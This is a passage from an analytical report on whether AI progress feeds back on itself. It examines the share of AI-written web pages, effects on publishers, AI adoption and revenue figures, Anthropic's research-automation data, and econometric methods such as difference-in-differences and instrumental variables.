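AI's share of all existing pages can keep rising after its share of new pages has levelled off. If AI wrote 10 per cent of existing pages and half of all new ones, for example, and new pages replaced a fifth of the total each year, its share of the total would rise to 18 per cent after one year, 24 per cent after two and 30 per cent after three. Each rise is smaller than the last, so a constant share of new pages cannot explain a lasting acceleration. On .com pages in the Pew samples, the share flagged as AI rose by 1.2 percentage points between the first and second halves of 2025, and by 2.7 points in the following half-year. AI's share of new pages is therefore probably still rising among the kinds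 of pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product pages, unless recent crawls contain more new pages.

### Correcting for detector errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake: it flags some human pages (false positives) and misses some AI pages. Pages from before ChatGPT give a rough measure of the first kind, since very few of them can contain AI text. Bestvater and colleagues report these flagged shares:

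| Half-year beginning | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1.09% | 0.83% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| July 2021 | 1.04% | 1.02% | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| January 2022 | 1.08% | 0.68% | 0.51% | 0.39% |
| January 2026 | 9.35% | 4.59% | 1.03% | 0.76% |

The false-positive rate on .com pages is thus about 1 per cent. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged very few of the early pages. This supports the view that Open Pangram's flags on early pages are errors.

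If p is the true share of AI pages, s the proportion of AI pages that the detector catches and f the proportion of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f, and therefore p = (flagged share − f)/(s − f).

For .com pages in early 2026, the flagged share is 9.35 per cent and the false positive rate, f, is about 1.07 per cent. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector catches 72.5 per cent of English text written entirely by AI (s), although they set it at a different threshold. The corrected share is (9.35 − 1.07)/(72.5 − 1.07), or about 11.6 per cent. It would be about 17 per cent if the detector caught only half of AI pages, and about 8 per cent if it caught all of them. At this flagged share, uncertainty about missed pages affects the estimate much more than false positives do.

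But where AI text is rare, as on .edu pages, the early rate of about 0.5 per cent would account for half of the flags in 2026. The .gov figure for 2026 is based on about five flagged pages out of 669, which is too few to show a trend.

The correction also assumes that false positives are as common now as in 2021. This assumption could fail if people pick up AI's style. In the Pew samples, em dashes have become about twice as frequent since 2023, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. Most of the increase probably comes from AI text, but a detector may increasingly flag people who write the same way.

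### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 per cent of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, more than three times the Pew figure for the previous month. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram.

The correction explains only a small part of the gap. The false-positive rate in the larger study was 4.5 per cent on English-only pages from before 2022. With this rate and the 72.5 per cent detection rate, the formula implies that a true share of 32.8 per cent came from the detector flagging about 27 per cent of pages, so the two studies differed widely before any correction.

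One cause is Pew Research Center's threshold, which it chose to match the commercial detector. The lower rate of false positives suggests that this threshold is stricter and so misses more AI text. Another is that Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58 per cent of what Common Crawl had captured. Short pages and login screens seldom contain AI writing, so leaving them out raises the share of pages that do.

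The 24 per cent figure for all languages is probably less certain than its published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent suggests. In tests on languages other than English, Open Pangram detected only 36 per cent of AI texts, and those texts came from 2023 models. The estimate also uses a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages, but in the fitted model Binoculars hardly distinguishes AI pages from human ones. The fitted model also does not account for similarities between pages on the same site.

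All four studies use a detector made by Pangram, so a fault common to its products would affect them all. Graphite provides the best check, because it also used GPTZero and Copyleaks, which show a similar trend. In its tests, each detector wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of older articles as AI-generated and on average missed less than 2 per cent of new AI articles. Correcting for errors that small would barely change Graphite's 50 per cent figure. However, the AI articles it tested came straight from AI systems, and such text is easier to recognise than text that a person has edited.

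### Similarity, tone and false claims

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether web text changed as AI's share grew. They measured similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pairs of AI-written or AI-assisted sites averaged 0.070, 33 per cent higher than the 0.053 average for pairs of other sites. The AI sites also scored 107 per cent higher on positive tone.

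Both measures rose across the 33 monthly samples as AI's share rose (correlations of 0.47 and 0.56). These correlations are weak evidence that AI caused the rise, because anything else that changed steadily over the period would also correlate with AI's share. The direct comparison of sites avoids this problem, but people may use AI mostly for writing that is cheerful and similar anyway, such as advertising. The similarity result fits Peterson's model, in which AI text clusters near the centre of what is known. However, both similarity scores are close to zero, so most pairs of sites still have little in common.

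The team found no significant rise in the similarity of writing styles, although 83 per cent of American respondents to its survey thought that distinctive styles were disappearing. It also found no significant fall in links to other sites, another feared change.

The team found no rise in false claims either, but this test was much smaller. An AI model picked out up to five checkable claims per site, and 50 people each checked the claims from five sites. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* gives a total of roughly 250 sites, compared with about 10,000 addresses a month in the main study. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since the checkers' assignments overlapped by a fifth.

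That amounts to at most 1,250 claims over 33 months. If the share of false claims had risen from 5 per cent in the first half of the period to 7 per cent in the second (invented figures), a test of this size would probably have missed it. It also could not detect claims too vague to check. The result is evidence against a large rise in plainly false statements, but it is weak evidence about the slow growth of errors that Bos and Bosi's model describes.

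### What people read

People read some pages more than others. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by how many other sites link to them and how well linked those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent in the least central, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two least central tiers account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021.

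The tiers allow a rough estimate of how much AI text someone following links at random would see. The most central tier has about 4 per cent of pages but 30 per cent of the link-based weight. If the figures for three of the tiers lie between those published for the other three, AI text would make up about 16 to 21 per cent of what this person saw, compared with 24 per cent of pages. Real readers also use search engines and apps, so this is only a proxy.

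Graphite reports that AI articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, which would further reduce their readership. It suspects that these articles get fewer visits but has not measured this.

None of these samples includes the answers people read in chatbots or in Google's AI summaries. In Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, the summaries reduced clicks to websites. AI text could therefore be a large share of everything people read, even if it is a smaller share of the web pages they visit than of the pages that exist.

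UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla and colleagues, who followed 2,041 Americans who took up a chatbot in its first year and compared them with people who had not yet done so. Nothing measurable changed for about five months. The chatbot users' searches then fell to 21.7 per cent below their earlier average.

The sites that lost visits were mostly small. Padilla and colleagues ranked sites by traffic and split them into four groups with equal total traffic. The top group contained seven sites and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Chatbot users' traffic to the bottom group fell by 41.8 per cent, while traffic to the 500 largest sites did not fall significantly. Comparing these users with later adopters is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but people choose when to start using a chatbot, and their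 other habits may change at the same time.

### Contributions to online communities

The human-knowledge loop depends on what people write, which may not decline at the same rate as what they read. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, was among the first sites to suffer visibly, because its users were also early chatbot users. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, cite two studies of reduced contributions to online knowledge communities after generative AI arrived. One is by Burtch and colleagues, which Bos and Bosi also cite, and the other, by Lyu and colleagues (2025), concerns Wikipedia.

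The evidence on Wikipedia's readers is mixed. Padilla and colleagues found no apparent effect in 2023, and suggested that people still wanted an authoritative source when chatbots often invented facts. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported about 8 per cent fewer human page views than a year earlier, and attributed the fall to both generative AI and social media. Without a comparison group, that figure cannot separate the two causes. It also covers only readers, and Wikipedia could lose many of them without losing the small group who write most of it.

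A drop in contributions to a forum would not by itself show how much knowledge had been lost. If people take mainly routine questions to chatbots, the forum loses many posts but little new information. To attribute the drop to AI, researchers need to compare the forum with similar communities that AI affected less, such as forums on subjects that chatbots handle badly. To quantify AI's effect on shared knowledge in a model, they also need to know whether the missing posts would have added new information.

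### What news publishers did

Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, mainly in the period before Google introduced its AI summaries in May 2024. About three-quarters of the sites instructed OpenAI's web crawlers not to collect their pages. The researchers compared sites that had already blocked AI crawlers with sites that blocked them later or never did.

Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent in the six weeks after a site blocked AI crawlers. All three traffic datasets gave similar estimates, but in the main analysis only one was clearly different from zero. After about 20 weeks, the estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention blocked sites less often, so fewer people think of visiting them. If so, AI use brings publishers some visits and takes others away.

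The publisher loop also assumes that publishers with less income produce less. The study has three measures of this:

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| article and section elements in page code | 100 large retail sites | 31% lower after ChatGPT's release |
| new addresses for text and articles | none | moderate decrease |
| job postings for editorial staff | postings for other jobs at the same publishers | about 7.6 more a month per publisher |

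The first result is only suggestive. Its p-value is 0.073 after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The measure also counts elements in a page's code, so a redesign could change it even if journalists wrote the same amount. Over the same period, interactive elements rose by 68 per cent and advertising technology by 50 per cent relative to the retail sites, which suggests that publishers were redesigning their pages.

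By contrast, postings for editorial jobs declined more slowly than postings for other jobs. Publishers were therefore not singling out writers and editors for cuts, but they may still have been hiring fewer of them.

Individual cases since then look worse. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and UCLA Anderson Review links this to the company's decision to cut 21 per cent of its staff. One company's experience cannot show what would have happened without AI, and Google disputes the wider claim that AI is reducing search traffic to websites, describing the clicks it sends them as relatively stable. It is plausible that publishers produce less when they lose visits, but Zhao and Berman's data mostly end before the main fall in search traffic, so they can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

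### What reaches training data

None of these studies measures the share of AI text in the data that developers train on. Those by Bestvater and colleagues and by Visokay and colleagues come closest, because they sampled pages of every age from Common Crawl and, unlike Graphite, did not limit their samples to articles. Developers of language models rely heavily on that archive, but they filter it, give more weight to some sources and add text from elsewhere, and the studies don't account for these steps.

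In a hypothetical crawl of 24 AI pages and 76 human ones, a filter that removes two-thirds of the AI pages and a tenth of the human ones would reduce AI's share from 24 per cent to about 10 per cent. If AI text is mostly on obscure sites, a filter that favours well-linked sites would remove some of it without needing to detect AI writing.

Blocking crawlers removes human writing from web archives. Just under 60 per cent of the 500 largest news sites block AI crawlers, compared with less than 10 per cent of the largest retailers. Some news sites in Zhao and Berman's study also blocked Common Crawl's own crawler. Archives that respect these requests therefore lose journalism faster than they lose product pages. If the missing pages are mostly human-written, estimates based on Common Crawl can overstate the share of AI text on the web as a whole.

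The relevant share also depends on what a developer collects. An entire new crawl contains both old and new pages, a mix that Visokay and colleagues estimate to be 24 per cent AI. If the developer already has the older pages and adds only new ones, the share among the additions is closer to the 35 per cent that Dolezal and colleagues report, or to Graphite's 50 per cent if most of the additions are articles. In Turgeman and Tirer's theory, generated data starts to slow learning once its share exceeds 50 per cent.

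## Measurements of adoption, revenue and investment

Governments, companies and journalists publish figures for most of the quantities in the revenue loop, but some are much better checked than others:

| Quantity | Latest figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | 25.0%, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | government survey |
| weekly ChatGPT users | about 1.2 billion, autumn 2026 | calculated from press reports of what OpenAI told investors |
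| OpenAI revenue | $10 billion, July to September 2026 | unnamed source |
| OpenAI run rate | about $50 billion a year, end of November 2026 | press report |
| Anthropic revenue, full year | $4.6 billion, 2025 | filing with the US regulator, probably audited |
| Anthropic revenue, quarter | $17.0 billion, July to September 2026 | filing with the US regulator, probably unaudited |
| capital spending by four large technology firms | about $725 billion, planned for 2026 | the companies' own plans |

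US rules require listed companies to publish audited annual accounts, but their quarterly accounts can be unaudited. OpenAI is not listed, so the public learns its figures mainly through people who describe its investor presentations to journalists.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks on whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) warns that answers from before and after the change are not comparable. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12 per cent in September 2025 to about 30 per cent by February 2026, largely because of the new wording.

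Under the broader question, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to a table of the bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It rose by about 2 points in the first 24 weeks and 5 in the next 22. The bureau then changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two results under this wording were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent. Results often move by a point from one survey to the next, so it is still unclear whether the new wording has had any effect.

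Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

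Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption around the end of 2025 at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, which found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The highest figure, 86 per cent, comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had taken the bank's training programme for small businesses, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18 per cent of the AI users in that survey had fully integrated it into their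 main operations.

A model of the revenue loop requires data on how much work firms give to AI, which none of these percentages measures. A firm that drafts one email with AI counts the same as one that uses it to run all its customer service.

### The Bass model and the final level of adoption

The standard model of how a new product spreads is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Let M be the number who will eventually adopt and A the number who have adopted so far. In each period,

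new adopters = (p + q × A/M) × (M − A).

The first bracket is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. It adds p, the effect of outside influences such as advertising, to q × A/M, the effect of imitation, which strengthens as more people adopt. The second bracket is the number of people who have not yet adopted. Imitation forms a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking pool of non-adopters forms a balancing one.

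Suppose M is 100 per cent of firms, p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.4 (all invented). In the first year nobody has adopted yet, so 0.03 × 100 = 3 per cent of firms do so. In the second year the chance is 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.042, and 0.042 × 97 adds 4.1 per cent. In the third, 0.058 × 92.9 adds 5.4 per cent. The next table compares this path with one in which only half of all firms will ever adopt, with p at 0.06 and q at 0.43:

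| Year | Final level 100% | Final level 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 28 | 25 |
| 10 | 81 | 48 |

Multiplying out the brackets shows why the early years are so similar:

new adopters = pM + (q − p)A − qA²/M.

The first two terms are the same in both columns, because pM is 3 and q − p is 0.37 in each. Only the last term distinguishes the two final levels, and it stays small until A is a sizeable fraction of M.

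The Census series has the same problem. The 12-week average share of firms using AI was about 17.9 per cent around late December 2025 and 23.3 per cent around the end of August 2026. With p set to zero for simplicity, both points fit a curve with a final level of 40 per cent and a q of 0.79 a year, or one with a final level of 90 per cent and a q of 0.50. Between those dates the curves differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for the survey to detect. By August 2031 they reach 39 and 73 per cent.

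The Bass model also assumes that M never changes and that adopters never stop, whereas the Census Bureau counts current users, who can stop. If better AI makes the product worth using for more firms, M rises, which is how the model would represent the effect of capability on use. But imitation alone can make adoption speed up for years while AI stays the same, so faster adoption is not in itself evidence of the revenue loop.

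### Users, run rates and revenue

OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. A weekly user may have asked only one question, so this figure too measures how widely people use AI and is a poor guide to how much they use it.

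Companies often report their revenue as a run rate, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. Run rates are easy to get wrong. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion, but *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) describes later reports that it was approaching $50 billion. According to the *Financial Times*, the higher figure came from investors trying to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

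Quarterly revenue can be used as a rough check on the run rate. OpenAI's finance chief said the run rate grew by 70 per cent from the end of June to the end of September. If it ended at $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, and steady growth would have brought in about $9.7 billion over the quarter. If it ended at $70 billion, the quarter would have brought in about $13.6 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites a person familiar with the matter for its $10 billion figure. That figure fits the lower run rate.

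OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, even though the company had released its GPT-6.2 models that month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* (Gupta). OpenAI had told investors in October that it expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now take 40 per cent growth in one month. The new models had been out for only two weeks, and a billing error had undercharged many subscribers for using them, so the two flat months don't show that more capable models no longer bring in more revenue.

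Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from the documents it filed before listing its shares. Revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In the first three quarters of 2026 it was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects that growth has since picked up again.

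Most of this growth seems to come from customers using AI more heavily. Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much in September as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Over about the same period, the share of US firms using AI rose by less than half. A model that used the Census percentage as a proxy for AI use would miss most of what drives Anthropic's revenue.

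### Who pays for the computing power

Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion covered just under half of its operating expenses, leaving an operating loss of $10.9 billion.

Anthropic's filings also give a first idea of how computing costs rise with revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and its spending on computing and infrastructure was about 4.3 times as high. On average, 1 per cent more revenue went with about 0.57 per cent more spending. This is not a clean estimate of the elasticity in the revenue loop, because spending also raises revenue by letting a company serve more customers, and because investors had already paid for much of the computing power in the earlier period. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power,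 since Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for capacity under its long contracts.

Future spending depends much more on investors. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. When it listed its shares in November, it raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion in a private sale to seven technology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The total is about three times what its customers had paid it in the previous nine months.

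Some of the seven investors, including Nvidia and Google, sell chips or computing services, so part of the money they invest may return to them as orders. Such investment is weaker evidence of demand for AI than the same sum from customers, and it can stop quickly. The Korea Times reports that investors increasingly doubt whether the returns will justify the spending and the debt.

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The planned total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

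### Soaring spending and a steady index

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found that each doubling of training computing power is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. At that rate, a rise of 14 to 16 points a year requires effective computing power to grow about nine- to twelvefold annually. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as they estimate, training computing power must grow three- to fourfold a year to account for the rest.

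The index's steady rise is some evidence against an acceleration already under way. If effective computing power were growing at an ever faster rate, the index should gain more points each year, and it hasn't. A feedback loop below the growth threshold, with steadily growing inputs, would produce a straight line like this one. Sustaining the rise is also expensive. If every 15 points took another 77 per cent increase in capital spending, the four firms would need to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027.

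But the index cannot show that feedback is weak, partly because a point has no fixed practical value. As an invented example, suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled with every 5 points at first and with every 4 later. Task length would then double faster over time while the index rose in a straight line. A straight line may also result from two opposite changes that cancel out. If harder research alone would have cut this year's gain from 15 points to 12, and help from AI added back the other 3, the index would look the same as if neither had happened.

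Much of the computing power that companies have committed to buy is not yet running, so it has yet to affect capability. A modest acceleration would also take time to show. If progress sped up by a fifth, the index would gain only about 1.5 extra points in six months, which could easily be the difference in score between one model release and the next.

### What Anthropic reports about automating its research

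More direct evidence would come from inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| code merged per engineer per day | 1, in 2024 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| speed-up of a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
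| success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |

Anthropic's later filing puts Claude's share of contributions to its code in September at more than 90 per cent.

None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the 52-fold speed-up does not carry over to real training runs. A Claude model judged whether the coding tasks had succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain in output in their calibration, which was the median guess of 130 employees in March 2026. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

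Anthropic tested the research judgement of Claude models on 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful path. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

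Anthropic has also said that it sees no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with an eightfold rise in code if other parts of the work have become bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that code review has become one, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

METR's researchers say that laboratories have released useful data on this question but could release much more, and they have published a list of the data they want. Volumes of code are the worst measure of the link they consider most uncertain, from capability to the speed of algorithmic progress. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. That interest is a reason to want outsiders to check the figures, though it doesn't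 make them wrong.

### More activity than output

Studies of other firms also find that activity grows much faster than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A model that measured output by the volume of code would therefore overstate the effect of AI several times over. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is particularly important for the revenue loop, because unused software is unlikely to earn much.

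In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. One reason may be that people still used it little. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. At its present pace, the ECI would rise by about 45 points in that time, so output would grow by less than 0.02 per cent per point. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, output must grow by about 7 per cent per point for the economic loop to make up the shortfall in the research loop. The executives may be too cautious, and they were surveyed before the faster adoption of mid-2026, but their output forecast would have to be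 several hundred times too low for the economy as a whole to make up that shortfall. If the revenue loop is strong anywhere at present, it is inside the AI companies, whose revenue has grown far faster than their customers' output.

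## How to tell a feedback loop from growth with another cause

Anthropic's revenue and its spending on computing have risen together, but that doesn't show how strongly either affects the other. A third cause, such as eager investors, can also raise both.

### Why a plain regression misleads

Suppose two quantities, x and y, affect each other. Each rises by 0.3 when the other rises by 1, and each also receives random shocks, u and v, which are independent and equal in size on average:

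x = 0.3y + u

y = 0.3x + v

A plain regression of y on x fits a straight line whose slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Solving the two equations gives x = (u + 0.3v)/0.91 and y = (v + 0.3u)/0.91. The covariance is then proportional to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the variance of x to 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, so the slope is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. This is nearly double the true effect of 0.3 because the slope also includes the effect of y on x, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

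Multiplying the two slopes makes the error worse. Regressing x on y also gives 0.55, so treating both slopes as link strengths gives a loop gain of 0.30, when the true gain is 0.09.

The same pattern can arise without a loop. Each unit of x might raise y by 0.55 while y has no effect on x, or a common cause might account for 55 per cent of the variation in each, with neither affecting the other. Both cases give the same slope and correlation as the loop.

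A feedback loop is harder to identify when both quantities grow over time, because any two steadily rising series have a correlation close to 1. Checking which rose first doesn't reliably show which caused the other. AI companies buy chips for the demand they expect, so their spending can rise before the revenue that motivated it.

Faster growth is also weak evidence of a feedback loop. In simulations by Burtsev, AI takes 24 years to reach an illustrative threshold for artificial general intelligence if it doesn't help develop itself. Feedback too weak to amplify itself shortens this to about 21 years, but more staff or computing power could do the same without feedback.

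### Randomised access

To measure the effect of x on y, researchers need a change in x that y did not cause. In the example, if something outside the loop raises x by 1, x ends up 1.10 higher and y 0.33 higher once the effects have fed back through the loop. Dividing y's rise by x's rise gives 0.3, the true effect.

Random assignment creates such a push, as in the trial that hid Google's AI summaries from some users. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Access to an AI assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2 per cent, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1 per cent. Identifying the problem took about 39 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly nine minutes. A modeller who used the larger figure for productivity would overstate the link more than sevenfold.

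Both figures measure the effect of offering the assistant, whether or not anyone used it. They therefore suit a model that starts from deployment but understate the effect of using it. Trials like this are also usually too small and too short to show what would happen if everyone adopted AI.

### Staggered release

When nobody can randomise access, researchers can compare groups that AI reached at different times or to different degrees. Suppose average grades rise by 5 points in courses where AI can do much of the work and by 2 points in other courses. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, 3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

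*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in this way before and after ChatGPT's release. The paper states that AI systems, students' use of them, and teachers' rules and grading have all changed since then. If teachers changed AI-exposed courses the most, the comparison measures the combined effect of students' AI use and teachers' reactions.

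Comparisons based on adoption dates are unreliable when people choose when to adopt. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), that choice may depend on skill, motivation or the demands of a project. Zhao and Berman found that news sites lost about 7 per cent of their visits after blocking AI crawlers, but this finding has a similar weakness, because publishers that expected to lose readers may have been keener to block crawlers.

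Studying an unexpected event avoids some of these problems. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses the sudden leak of an image generator, which buyers and sellers could not have prepared for.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The country's data protection authority had objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, so the timing was unrelated to Italians' productivity.

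Two versions of one study reached very different results. One version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), followed about 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. Output here means software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and they made releases on only about 2.4 per cent of days. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

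The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users in Italy and three nearby countries, for four working days before the block and four after. It finds no significant overall effect on output, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 per cent in the chance that a user was active on a given day. But Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, such as a bug report. Less experienced users, defined only by having an account that dated from 2017 or later, became roughly 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been misleading or distracting them.

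The block was also easy to avoid. Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, and other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not observe who still used ChatGPT. Their overall result could mean that ChatGPT had little effect on output, or that the block had little effect on AI use.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a study of financial analysts. They used AI-text detection and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the block. The Italian analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. News about the firms is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both groups, and detector errors that are equally common in both groups would largely cancel out. Forecasts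 became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

### ChatGPT outages

Outages are much shorter than Italy's block, but there have been many of them, so one unusual week affects the results less. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading declined during ChatGPT outages, especially in firms with fresh news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) puts the fall in trading by private investors at 5.6 per cent.

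Busy markets could instead have caused the outages by leading so many people to consult ChatGPT that it failed. This is less likely because He's result holds when she excludes days with company news or major American economic announcements. Researchers can also use outages to test an earlier finding. In research described in Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), ChatGPT's apparent effect almost disappeared during outages, which would not have happened if something else had caused the effect.

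These studies show that people used ChatGPT for professional work and that losing it changed what they did. They cover only hours or weeks, which is too short for the change to feed back through any of the main loops. Taking AI away is also not the reverse of introducing it, because people who have stopped practising a skill may do worse without AI than they did before they adopted it. A ban can therefore make AI look more useful than it was.

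### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable changes x but affects y only through x. Researchers estimate x's effect on y by dividing the variable's effect on y by its effect on x. If a ban cut analysts' AI use by 40 per cent and the number of forecasts they made by 4 per cent (invented figures), each 10 per cent cut in AI use would reduce forecasts by 1 per cent.

The calculation fails if the instrument affects y other than through x. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that output fell because programmers spent time getting round the ChatGPT ban. If so, dividing that fall by the drop in AI use would wrongly attribute the loss to reduced use of ChatGPT. An instrument that barely changes x is also unreliable, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors.

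Good instruments for the links inside AI companies are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to use variation in relative prices to estimate how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. The results were inconclusive. Prices are also a doubtful instrument because AI companies buy enough chips to influence their price. A delay in connecting to the power grid might work better, since it would limit one company's computing power for reasons unrelated to its research.

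### Joining the links

Multiplying the measured links gives the loop gain but also combines their errors. If each of three links is uncertain by 30 per cent and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or 52 per cent. The combined error is larger when the errors have a common cause. For example, if all three estimates are 30 per cent too high, the product is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times the true value.

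How much this matters depends on how strong the loop is:

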